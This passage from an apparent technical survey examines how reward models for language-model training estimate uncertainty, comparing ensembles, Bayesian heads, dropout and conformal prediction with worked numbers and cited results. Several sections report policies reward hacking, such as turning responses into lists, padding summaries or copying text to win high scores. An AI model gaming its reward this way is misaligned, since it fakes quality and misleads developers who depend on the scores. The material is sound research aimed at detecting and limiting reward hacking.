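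Using several complete reward models takes a lot of memory and time. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes these demands as prohibitive for large language models when the scoring happens during policy training. An ensemble needs less of both if its members share most of the network and have separate heads, the small final parts that turn the network's internal representation into a score.

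Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, tested a shared network of 1.3 billion parameters with three linear heads, using the lowest of the three scores as the reward. Policies trained on this reward did about as well as those trained with three separate reward models, and both did better than policies trained with a single one. The shared version needed one pass through the preference data instead of three. However, its heads can differ only in how they weight the features that the shared network represents. If the network represents a true date and an invented one identically, each head will give both dates the same score.

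LoRA (low-rank adaptation) allows more variety because each ensemble member can have its own adapters throughout the network. An adapter is the product of two thin matrices, added to a large weight matrix whose original weights stay fixed. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters protected against reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

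Pretraining each ensemble member separately is the option that takes the most compute. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes. Within each size, the models differed only in the seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text.

### Substitutes that need only one model

A Bayesian linear head calculates the spread directly. *RewardUQ* gives the standard construction. A fixed language model turns a prompt and response into a vector of features z, and the reward is θᵀz, the sum of the features weighted by θ. The prior on θ is a normal distribution centred on zero, with a precision λ that sets how strongly it holds the weights near zero. Training finds the most probable θ. The Laplace approximation then treats the remaining uncertainty about θ as a normal distribution around that value, with covariance H⁻¹:

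H = Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI  and  u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

The sum runs over all training pairs, I is the identity matrix, and u is the standard deviation of the reward. The weight w is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability for the pair, so pairs with p near 0.5 get the most weight. *RewardUQ* sets every w to 1 to save computation.

Suppose z has two features, length and factual accuracy, and λ is 1. Annotators compared 1,000 pairs of responses that differed by one unit in length but were equally accurate. The diagonal entries of H are then 1,001 for length and 1 for accuracy. A response with a length of 3 and an accuracy of 0 has u = 3/√1,001 = 0.09, and one with a length of 0 and an accuracy of 3 has u = 3. The higher uncertainty for the second response is appropriate because the training data contained no information about accuracy.

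The value of 0.09 reflects only how many pairs differed in length, regardless of which response won. If we swapped the winner and loser in every pair, the model's ranking would reverse, but every u would stay the same. If annotators consistently preferred padded answers, more of their comparisons would reduce the head's uncertainty while training it to score padding highly.

Dropout at test time imitates an ensemble. Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero, normally only during training. If the developer leaves it on afterwards, each pass gives a slightly different score, and the mean and standard deviation over many passes replace r̄ and s. *RewardUQ* applies 20 random dropout patterns to a language model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to preferences without a separate reward model. The reward is based on how much more probable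 a response is under the trained model than under the original. All 20 passes use the same trained weights, so an error in those weights tends to appear in every pass. The spread also depends on the dropout rate, which the developer picks.

A network can also output a variance v along with each score r, so that the reward is a normal distribution with mean r and variance v. A pair's preference probability is then the average of σ(r − r′ + ε), where ε has variance v + v′. Without the variances, a lead of two points implies a probability of 0.88. If each response has a variance of 4, this falls to about 0.73. *RewardUQ* leaves the method out of its comparison and classes such a variance as noise in the data, not epistemic uncertainty. The predicted variance can show that annotators disagree about a kind of answer, but it would be low for a wrong answer that nearly all of them like.

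### How RewardUQ compared the methods

*RewardUQ* compares the quality of the uncertainty estimates from four methods, whereas most earlier studies tested whether a single method improved a policy. The four methods are an ensemble of 20 small neural-network heads on a fixed language model, an ensemble of 8 LoRA adapters, dropout on a DPO model, and the Bayesian linear head. Each gives a response an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where u is the method's uncertainty and β is a scaling factor.

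A prediction about a pair counts as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. It counts as true if the preferred response has the higher score. Suppose a reward model gives these results on 1,000 pairs:

| | Intervals apart | Intervals overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked correctly | 500 | 250 |
| Ranked wrongly | 50 | 200 |

The confident-true rate is 500/1,000 = 0.50 and the confident-false rate is 50/1,000 = 0.05. Both are shares of all pairs. Among the 550 confident predictions, 9.1% are wrong. To compare methods by one number, *RewardUQ* combines the two rates with the share ranked correctly, here 0.75:

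score = 0.50 / (0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) − 0.05 / (0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.50

The constant 0.2 is a compromise between 0, which would make the score depend only on how confidence differs between right and wrong predictions, and 1, which would make it the confident-true rate minus the confident-false rate.

The confident-false rate differs from the false positive rate F. Swapping the order of a pair turns a false positive into a false negative, so on preference pairs the false positive and false negative rates both equal the share of pairs ranked wrongly. A prediction can also be confident and true when both responses are bad. Suppose 1987 and 1961 are both wrong answers, and the interval for 1987 lies wholly above the interval for 1961. The prediction agrees with most annotators, but a reward model that accepts 1987 has still made a false positive.

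*RewardUQ* also introduces a calibration error for the bounds. The lowest plausible probability that y beats y′ combines the bottom of y's interval with the top of the interval for y′:

p_low = σ((r − βu) − (r′ + βu′))

The method sorts pairs into bins by p_low and computes

bound error = Σ (|B_m| / n) × max(mean p_low in B_m − observed frequency in B_m, 0)

A bin with an average lower bound of 0.80 and an observed frequency of 0.74 contributes 0.06 times its share of the pairs to the bound error. A bin whose average lower bound is below the observed frequency contributes nothing, however large the gap. The upper bounds give the same total, because each pair counts in both orders. A model with very wide intervals has a bound error near zero but makes few confident predictions, so the researchers first required a low calibration error and a low bound error on validation data, then picked the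 settings with the best combined score.

The researchers trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested on RewardBench. They started from general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA and dropout methods need more computation, so the researchers ran them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

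The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of small heads, which keep the language model fixed, gained the most from starting with a Skywork model. When they started from a general Qwen3 model, they did worse than the LoRA and dropout methods, which can adjust the representation. The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on one of the training sets.

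Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The rate of confident errors fell more slowly with size than the rate of confident correct predictions rose. The expected calibration error was typically below 0.10. According to the project page for *RewardUQ*, the bound error stayed below 0.04 in every configuration, but the paper says only that it was typically below 0.04 and reports a sharp spike for the ensemble of small heads on the general 32-billion-parameter model.

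The evaluation used existing responses and trained no policy on the scores. The researchers chose this design to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from other factors in policy training. It therefore doesn't show how the methods behave on outputs that a policy has learned to produce because they score well.

### Training policies against an ensemble

Two studies from 2023 tested ensembles under optimisation, using models that are small and old by today's standards. Coste and colleagues replaced human judgement with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, which labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They then trained five smaller reward models with different seeds and used the gold model to score policies.

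The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, with up to 12,500 responses per prompt and reward models of 44 million parameters. Ensembles achieved final gold scores up to about 30% higher than a single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Overoptimisation did not occur when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or penalising variance, but it did occur with the mean when labels were noisy.

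The results were weaker when the policy itself was trained with PPO. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's rewards or penalising their variance reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Adding a small KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, removed it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be twenty times larger, and the policy improved much less. With noisy labels, training against the mean increased the variance among the members' rewards to about 2.5 times its initial value, compared with a rise of about 20% under the variance penalty.

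This design favours ensembles because flipped labels are random errors, whereas human annotators also make systematic ones, such as preferring long answers. If the gold model has such a bias, the bias becomes part of the experiment's measure of true quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their three tasks, helpful dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. For each task and model size, they fine-tuned five pretrained models with five random seeds each, giving 25 reward models. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For summaries at the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they ranked an average of 71.4% of pairs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

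The reward models' scores differed much more on responses picked by optimisation. When one reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.21 higher on average than random summaries. Reward models with the same pretraining scored those choices 1.96 higher, and those with different pretraining scored them 1.68 higher. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to one pretraining run, and an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed would have failed to detect about half of that quarter.

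The researchers then compared ensembles of five. A larger reward model judged how often the chosen response beat one from the initial policy.

| Reward used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean less one deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
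| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Pretraining the ensemble members separately helped most. The cautious rules did slightly worse than the plain mean here, but slightly better for summaries with the smallest reward models. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the members, so it may share their errors. A second judge, a language model that had not seen those preferences, also favoured ensembles but detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

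Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than selection did. The next table gives the larger reward model's average score for summaries after training with a weak or a very weak KL penalty. The ensembles use the mean.

| Reward model | 220M, weak | 220M, very weak | 770M, weak | 770M, very weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.46 | −1.78 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | −0.46 | −1.31 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
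| Five pretraining seeds | −0.34 | −0.82 | 1.85 | 2.04 |

Loosening the penalty lowered quality in every row for the smaller reward models, even with separate pretraining. Among the larger ones, only the ensemble with separate pretraining still improved.

Some kinds of reward hacking occurred with every ensemble. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training against the ensemble whose members were pretrained separately, about half of the policy's responses were lists, and the same happened after training against three of its five members individually. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post.

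The third task rewarded summaries that agreed with a news article, and the policy learned to write short ones with few numbers. All five ensemble members rewarded this strategy, which may be why ensembles brought only small gains on this task. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

Their explanation is that ensemble members disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but extrapolate similarly far from it. Suppose five members have learned to add 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points for every hundred words. Their disagreement grows with length, as it should. But the standard deviation grows by only 0.08 per hundred words, so the penalised score, the mean minus two standard deviations, still rises by 0.84. A policy trained on that score will keep writing longer responses.

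### Errors that all members share

In a hypothetical example, an ensemble of five reward models scores two answers from a policy. The first answer is bad, but it has a fault that no model detects, and its scores are 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 (standard deviation 0.16). The second is good but unlike anything in the training data, and its scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 (standard deviation 2.2).

| Rule | Bad answer | Unusual good answer |
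|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Minimum | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Mean less two deviations | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Formula by Hahami and colleagues, β = 1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

With a threshold of 4, the mean accepts both answers, while the three cautious rules reject the good answer and still accept the bad one, which is the false positive. Changing λ or β can't rank the good answer higher, because the two answers have the same mean and any penalty on spread lowers the good answer's score more.

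We can separate the two kinds of error by writing each member's error as c + d_k, where c is common to all members and d_k is specific to member k. If the parts are independent, then

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(d)/K

expected value of s² = Var(d)

Adding ensemble members shrinks Var(d)/K but leaves Var(c) unchanged, and the shared error c does not affect the observed disagreement. Afrin and Shihab (2026) derive this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* and prove that c cannot be determined from the scores alone. If we add any amount to an answer's true quality and subtract it from every member's error, all the scores stay the same. Five scores near 5 could mean a quality of 5 with no shared error, or a quality of 1 with a shared error of 4. The same kind of ambiguity leaves the class prior q undetermined when we reclassify good outputs as bad.

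Correlated errors also limit how much an ensemble is worth. If the average correlation between members' errors is ρ, K members reduce the variance as much as

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 and a hundred are worth 1.98. In tests with reward models from three model families, Afrin and Shihab found that four were worth about 1.5. They measured quality with another learned judge, and random errors in that judge look exactly like errors shared by the whole ensemble, so the true figure may be higher.

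They also let five reward models choose among 32 answers from a small language model to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging the five models' scores raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over single reward models, and reduced how far the chosen answer's score overstated its quality. Even so, only 10% of the chosen answers were correct, while 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. No other rule, including the minimum, clearly beat the mean. The small language model seldom answers correctly, so the test could have missed moderate differences between the rules.

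Afrin and Shihab also cite Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that the uncertainty of a reward model ensemble was only weakly related to its errors, and that using that uncertainty to choose which pairs to label worked no better than choosing at random.

The effect on F is easiest to calculate for the minimum, which accepts an output only if every member does. Suppose each member has T = 0.95 and F = 0.20, and members reject good outputs independently. In one case, they also accept bad outputs independently. In the other, all members accept the same tenth of bad outputs, and each independently accepts one in nine of the rest.

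| Members | T | F, independent errors | F, one tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.008 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.0003 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.0000001 | 0.100 |

When ensemble members share errors, going from three members to ten loses a quarter of the good outputs and hardly changes F. A developer without labelled bad outputs can't tell which of the last two columns applies, and methods that infer error rates from agreement between verifiers rely on an assumption about which one does.

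Taking the minimum score across the ensemble lowers the acceptance rate A, and F is at most A whenever A is below T. If 40% of the pool is good, five members with shared errors accept 37% of it, compared with 50% for one member, so the upper bound on F falls from 0.50 to 0.37. But this bound holds whether or not the members' disagreement is informative, and a stricter threshold on a single reward model would also lower A.

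### Members trained only on positives

When the training data contain only good examples, every member of the ensemble is trained without labelled bad outputs, and a new seed or a separate pretraining run doesn't supply any. Five discriminators trained to separate expert demonstrations from policy outputs all learn from labels that count the policy's good outputs as bad. If the experts have a recognisable style, all five can learn it, and they will then agree on a high score for a false statement written in that style.

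PU learning gives the members a common value of q instead. In the earlier pool, T is 0.95, A is 0.50 and the true q is 0.4, so F is 0.20. A developer who believes q is 0.5 trains five members with different seeds. All five accept 95% of the held-out positives, and they accept 49%, 49.5%, 50%, 50.5% and 51% of the pool. The formula F = (A − qT)/(1 − q) then gives estimates of 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07. Their mean is 0.05 and their standard deviation is 0.016, which suggests a precise estimate, but the true rates are between 0.18 and 0.22. The standard deviation doesn't reflect this error because all five estimates use the same wrong q.

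Giving each ensemble member a different q would make the members disagree, but the amount of disagreement would reflect only the range of values the developer chose. A Bayesian reward model has the same problem with its prior. In this pool, every q from 0 to 0.526 fits the data equally well, so only the prior can make one value in that range more probable than another. The expected F is 0.31 if the prior is uniform over q in that range, but 0.25 if it is uniform over F from 0 to 0.50. More data of the same kind would not change either figure.

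## Which error conformal prediction controls when every calibration example is positive

Ensembles and Bayesian heads estimate the uncertainty in a score, but they don't guarantee a limit on how often the score is wrong. Conformal prediction guarantees a limit for one kind of error. It uses held-out labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps the rate of that error at or below e, which the developer chooses. The guarantee holds for small samples and for any reward model, however poor. But the kind of error it limits depends on the held-out examples. If they are all good outputs, the guarantee covers only errors on good outputs.

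### From a rank to a threshold

Split conformal prediction is the simplest version of the method. The developer freezes the reward model, uses it to score n held-out examples (the calibration set), sorts the scores, and sets the threshold at a certain rank. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the general form of the procedure, which returns a set of possible labels that contains the correct one with probability at least 1 − e. A developer who only wants to accept or reject outputs can use the threshold directly.

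Suppose the calibration set holds 199 outputs known to be good, and e is 0.05. The rank is

k = ⌊e(n + 1)⌋ = ⌊0.05 × 200⌋ = 10

where the brackets mean rounding down. The developer rejects every new output that scores below the 10th smallest calibration score and accepts the rest.

The proof assumes that the score of a new good output and the 199 calibration scores are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in whatever order we list them. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. It falls below the 10th smallest calibration score exactly when it is one of the 10 lowest of the 200, which has probability 10/200 = 5%. Ties can only lower this probability, because an output that ties with the threshold passes.

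With fewer than 19 calibration examples, k is 0 and the rule accepts everything. The proof doesn't depend on how the reward model computes its scores. If the model returned random numbers, the rule would still accept 95% of new good outputs, but it would also accept 95% of bad ones.

The same rule can be written with a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below the new score) / (n + 1)

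The developer rejects the output if p ≤ e. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses this p-value to find outliers with a calibration set that contains none. The paper's terminology can confuse readers used to reward models, because its "false positive" is a clean example flagged as an outlier, which corresponds to a good output that the reward model rejects. Controlling that rate sets a lower bound on the true positive rate T but does not limit the false positive rate F.

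### Two kinds of failure behind the same calibration data

Suppose good outputs have normally distributed scores with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. With a large calibration set, the threshold is then near 1.36 for e = 0.05 and near 0.67 for e = 0.01. Suppose also that the policy can fail in two ways, each with scores that have a standard deviation of 1.

| Kind of bad output | Mean score | Accepted at e = 0.05 | Accepted at e = 0.01 |
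|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic reply | −0.70 | 2% | 8% |
| Fluent reply with an invented fact | 1.88 | 70% | 89% |

At e = 0.05, F is 0.02 if the policy's only error is going off topic, 0.70 if its only error is inventing facts, and 0.36 if it makes both errors equally often. The calibration scores are the same in all three cases, so the threshold and the guarantee are too. A smaller e raises F, because guaranteeing that a larger share of good outputs is accepted requires a lower threshold.

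An unlabelled pool adds only the limits on F that we derived earlier, because q is still unknown.

For example, *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) calibrated several phishing detectors on the same 2,000 legitimate emails with e = 0.01, then tested them on 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails. If we treat legitimate emails as the good outputs, the last column is F.

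| Detector | Legitimate emails flagged | Phishing and spam let through |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on similar emails | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of three random runs | 0.5% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4o, deterministic | 0.1% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o, one random run | 0.5% | 71.5% |

Every detector met the guarantee of flagging at most 1% of legitimate emails, but F ranged from 0.005 to 0.715. Bista and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover the detection rate.

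Coarse scores explain part of the spread. The deterministic GPT-4o detector returned only ten different values, and a threshold cannot separate emails with the same value. If too many legitimate emails share a suspicious score, the rule has to let the whole group through, including any phishing in it. BERT's low F may not carry over to other emails, because the public collections differ so much in vocabulary that a simple classifier could identify an email's collection 97.7% of the time.

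Mislabelled calibration examples tend to raise F further. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why standard conformal p-values become conservative when the supposedly clean set contains outliers. Suppose 10 of the 199 "good" outputs are bad and have the 10 lowest scores. The 10th smallest score then belongs to a bad output, so the threshold is too low. The rule is conservative in that it rejects fewer good outputs than the developer allowed, but it also accepts more bad ones.

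### Calibrating on bad outputs

To get a guarantee on F, the developer has to apply the same argument to a calibration set of bad outputs. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives the rule for spam filters. With n bad outputs, the developer computes k = ⌊e(n + 1)⌋ and accepts a new output only if it scores above the k-th highest bad score. A new bad output is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1, so it passes with probability at most k/(n + 1), which is at most e.

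| Bad outputs in the calibration set | k for e = 0.01 | Accept an output if it scores above |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0 | no threshold qualifies, so reject everything |
| 99 | 1 | the highest bad score |
| 999 | 10 | the 10th highest bad score |

Guaranteeing that F is at most 1% therefore requires at least 99 bad outputs. They must be exchangeable with the bad outputs the reward model will score, so a guarantee based on 99 off-topic replies would not cover replies containing invented facts.

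With this rule, a weak reward model lowers T instead of raising F. In the earlier example, a large calibration set of off-topic replies puts the threshold at 1.63, and the reward model accepts 91% of good outputs. If the bad outputs are fluent replies with invented facts, the threshold is 4.21 and the reward model accepts only 11% of good outputs.

Mixing good and bad examples in one calibration set doesn't achieve the same thing, because the guarantee then covers only the overall error rate. Vovk tested this on Spambase, a data set of 4,601 emails, with 999 calibration examples and e = 0.05. An error here means the set of predicted labels omitted the correct one. Over eight random splits, the error rate averaged 5.75% overall, but 3.64% for legitimate email and 9.06% for spam. When Vovk calibrated each class separately, the rates were 5.10% and 5.15%.

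### What the guarantee averages over

The 1% is an average over all calibration sets the developer might have drawn. If the threshold is the highest of 99 bad scores, and scores are continuous, the true F exceeds 1% for 37% of calibration sets and exceeds 3% for 5% of them. Bates and colleagues use the term calibration-conditional validity for the stronger property that, with high probability, the bound holds for the particular calibration set the developer has. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that this tends to reduce power somewhat. For a reward model, that means a higher threshold and a lower T, unless the developer finds more bad outputs.

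The guarantee also averages over prompts. Suppose 99% of bad outputs answer arithmetic questions and 1% answer medical ones. If the reward model accepts 0.5% of the bad arithmetic answers and 50% of the bad medical ones, F is just under 1%, but a user who asks only medical questions will still see half of the bad answers accepted.

Vovk proves that an exact guarantee for each individual case is impossible in any useful form, unless the same case has a positive probability of recurring. For example, an output unlike anything in the calibration set might be bad. If a rule must accept it at most 1% of the time when it is bad, whatever the data distribution, the rule has to reject it at least 99% of the time. Nothing in the calibration set shows whether the output is good or bad, so the rule has to reject it just as often when it is good.

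A practical compromise is to calibrate separately for each group of prompts. Vovk suggests that a typical group should contain at least about 100 examples. To limit F to 1% in each of ten subject areas, the developer would need at least 99 bad outputs from each area, or 990 in total.

### Conformal Alignment

Other conformal methods for language models guarantee something different from F. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) samples answers until the set has a chosen probability of containing at least one acceptable answer. A set with one good answer and four bad ones satisfies that guarantee, but the user still has to find the good one.

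Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of accepted outputs that are bad. Their method starts from reference data, meaning prompts for which somebody can check the model's output, for example against an expert's answer. Part of this data trains a predictor of whether an output is good, and the rest becomes the calibration set. For each new output j, the method computes

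p_j = (1 + number of bad calibration outputs that score at least as high as j) / (n + 1)

where n counts all calibration outputs, good and bad. A small p_j means that few known bad outputs did as well. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to test many hypotheses together, then sorts the p-values of the m new outputs, finds the largest R for which the R-th smallest is at most eR/m, and accepts those R outputs.

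This is equivalent to choosing the lowest threshold t at which an estimate of the false discovery rate is at most e:

estimate(t) = [m / (n + 1)] × (1 + bad calibration outputs scoring at least t) / (new outputs scoring at least t)

With 999 calibration outputs, 500 new outputs and e = 0.10, a developer might find the following.

| Threshold | Bad calibration outputs at or above it | New outputs at or above it | Estimate |
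|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 200 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 49 | 250 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 99 | 310 | 0.161 |

Of these thresholds, the developer picks 2 and accepts 250 outputs, of which about 25 should be bad.

The method counts labelled bad outputs in the numerator. Labels also help to train the predictor, but a poor predictor only makes the method accept fewer good outputs. If the calibration set contained 999 good outputs and no bad ones, the count would be zero at every threshold and every p-value would be 0.001. The method would accept all 500 new outputs and estimate a false discovery rate of 0.1%, even if 200 of them were bad. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, because it requires calibration outputs that are exchangeable with the new ones, and a set selected for being good doesn't meet that requirement.

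Gui and colleagues tested the method on answers that two older language models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, gave to 8,000 trivia questions. An answer counted as good if it overlapped enough with a reference answer. Averaged over 500 repetitions, the false discovery rate stayed within each target from 5% to 95%. With a few hundred reference examples, the method accepted a fairly high share of the good answers (its power). For comparison, they also tried accepting answers that the language model itself rated as at least 1 − e likely to be correct. This rule exceeded the target false discovery rate and accepted fewer of the good answers.

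With a 5% target, the method accepted about half of LLaMA's good answers but almost none of OPT's. In a second test, on computer-written chest X-ray reports, it also kept to its targets, but with lower power. A report counted as good if, according to an automatic labeller, it matched a radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that this labeller can disagree with human evaluation, and the guarantee covers only reports the labeller marks as bad.

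Limiting the false discovery rate does not necessarily limit F. About a quarter of LLaMA's answers were bad, so the method can accept every answer, which makes F equal to 1, and still meet a 30% target. At the 5% target, the reported figures imply an F of roughly 0.08. A fixed target restricts F less as the policy improves.

### When the bad outputs change

The calibration set may come from an earlier policy, or from a batch in which good outputs were more common. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, works out the consequences for the kind of p-value that Conformal Alignment uses. Suppose the scores of bad outputs have the same distribution in the calibration set and the new pool, and only the share of bad outputs differs. In large samples, the worst possible false discovery rate is

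b_new × min(1, e / b_cal)

where b_cal is the share of bad outputs in the calibration set and b_new is their share in the pool. With e = 0.10, a rise from 20% to 80% gives a false discovery rate of up to 40%. The p-value divides by the size of the whole calibration set, so it comes out too small when that set contains few bad outputs.

Choi fixes this by calibrating on the bad outputs alone and dividing by their number plus one. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025), which selects machine-made labels to trust, also builds its p-values from mislabelled calibration examples only. The false discovery rate then stays below e whatever the two shares are, as long as the bad outputs' scores keep the same distribution. If the calibration set has no bad outputs, every p-value is 1 and the method accepts nothing, which is much safer than accepting the whole pool.

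Having too few bad outputs for calibration also limits the method. With K of them, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), so the procedure accepts either nothing or at least m/(e(K + 1)) of the m new outputs. For m = 2,000, e = 0.10 and K = 199, the minimum is 100. If only 30 of the new outputs are good, at least 70% of any accepted set would be bad, and the method can keep the average share of accepted outputs that are bad within e only by usually accepting nothing.

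A change in the scores of bad outputs is more dangerous. Choi gives an example with 999 bad calibration outputs and 2,000 new outputs, of which about 80% are bad. If 1.5% of the new bad outputs score higher than anything in the calibration set, the false discovery rate can be at least 82% when the target is 10%. The example is deliberately extreme, because every good output scores below every bad one. But a policy that exploits a reward model does produce a small group of bad outputs with unusually high scores.

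Labelling a random sample of the new pool removes the dependence on old data. In Choi's version, the developer labels b outputs, finds B bad ones, and calibrates on those B alone, changing the target to e(b + 1)/(B + 1), capped at 1. If 80 of the 100 labelled outputs are bad and e is 0.10, the adjusted target is about 0.125. This controls the false discovery rate on average, provided the reward model was fixed beforehand. Choi tested these methods in simulations and on molecular screening, not on language outputs.

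Some shifts come from software settings rather than prompts. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examined eight small language models on four data sets, keeping the task the same but changing the sampling temperature or the numerical precision of the weights after calibration. Tests that kept the calibration settings substantially overstated reliability. A developer who calibrates a reward model and then compresses it to run faster should therefore recalibrate it.

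### Attempts to calibrate with fewer labels

*Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (2026) uses positive-unlabelled learning to reduce the number of labels that conformal selection needs. It treats calibration examples that meet the selection criterion as positives and everything else as unlabelled, then trains a classifier on the mixture. This removes the need for a separate training set, but the error guarantee still requires labelled calibration data and a slightly stricter condition than before.

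*Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (Flechsig and Pilz, 2025) calibrates on unlabelled examples, using estimated scores in place of the true ones. If the classifier's accuracy is 1 − β, the prediction sets contain the correct label with probability at least 1 − e − β. With e = 0.05 and an accuracy of 90%, this lower bound is 85%. The developer has to know the accuracy, which normally requires labels. Accuracy also combines the two kinds of error. If 5% of outputs are bad and the classifier labels every output good, its accuracy is 95% but its F is 1.

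## Conformal prediction applied to language reward models

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use conformal prediction in training or supervising language models. They calibrate different quantities, from the predicted rating of a response to how much a policy changes in one training step. None of them calibrates on bad outputs alone, which a direct guarantee on the false positive rate F would require. Most of the guarantees also assume that new outputs resemble the calibration outputs, but a policy's outputs keep changing during training.

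### An interval around each rating

The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, called UARM, replaces the single score of a reward model with K + 1 quantiles of the rating that a response would receive. It learns them from numerical ratings of single responses, using the pinball loss. If r is the actual rating and v is the prediction for the quantile at level τ, the loss is

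τ × (r − v) if r is above v, and (1 − τ) × (v − r) if r is below v

At τ = 0.9, the loss penalizes an underestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large overestimate, so it is lowest when 90% of ratings fall below v. The median serves as the reward.

Suppose K is 4 and the five quantiles for a response are 1, 2, 2.4, 3 and 5. They form four intervals, each with an estimated 25% chance of containing the rating. The narrowest single interval runs from 2 to 2.4, the narrowest block of two neighbouring intervals from 2 to 3, and the narrowest block of three from 1 to 3. The conformity score of a calibration response is the smallest number of intervals for which the narrowest block contains its actual rating. A rating of 2.8 would give this response a score of 2, and a rating of 1.5 would give it a score of 3.

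The developer then sorts the calibration scores. With 999 scores and an error rate e of 0.10, the 900th smallest score sets the number of intervals for every new response. If that number is 3, the response above gets an interval from 1 to 3, and a response with quantiles of −2, 3, 8, 15 and 22 gets an interval from −2 to 15.

If the new response is exchangeable with the calibration responses, its rating lies in the interval with probability at least 1 − e. The theorem states only this condition, but its proof also requires each block of intervals to contain the smaller blocks. This nesting can fail when ratings have two peaks, for example because annotators split between two views of an answer. The paper also proves a version of the guarantee for nearly every individual response, but it holds only as the amount of data goes to infinity and only if the predicted quantiles converge to the true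 ones.

UARM uses the width of the interval, but the lower end could support a decision. Call a response bad if its true rating is at most t, and accept it only if the whole interval lies above t. Every accepted bad response then has a rating outside its interval, which happens to at most a share e of all responses. Bad responses that pass make up a share (1 − q)F of the pool, where q is the share of good outputs, so

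F ≤ e / (1 − q)

With e = 0.10, the upper bound on F is 0.17 if q is 0.4 and 1 if q is 0.9. A developer with these ratings could get a tighter bound by calibrating only on the low-rated responses, which limits F to e for any q. If the calibration set contained only highly rated responses, neither bound would hold, because the interval for a bad response could lie entirely above t.

### Giving uncertain rewards less weight

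GRPO trains on groups of responses and weights each response by its advantage, which depends on the other rewards in the group, so one spurious score can distort all the advantages. The paper illustrates this with four responses to a request for a "brief and practical tip". One is short and useful and scores 8. Another is long, repetitive and full of buzzwords, but the reward model gives it 20, which lifts the group's mean to 9. The good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one +1.66, so training makes the good answer less likely and the bad one more likely.

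UARM's remedy treats the width of each interval as noise in the reward. For e = 0.10 the formulas are

noise_i = (width_i / 1.645)²

signal = max(0, variance of the group's rewards − average noise) + a tiny constant

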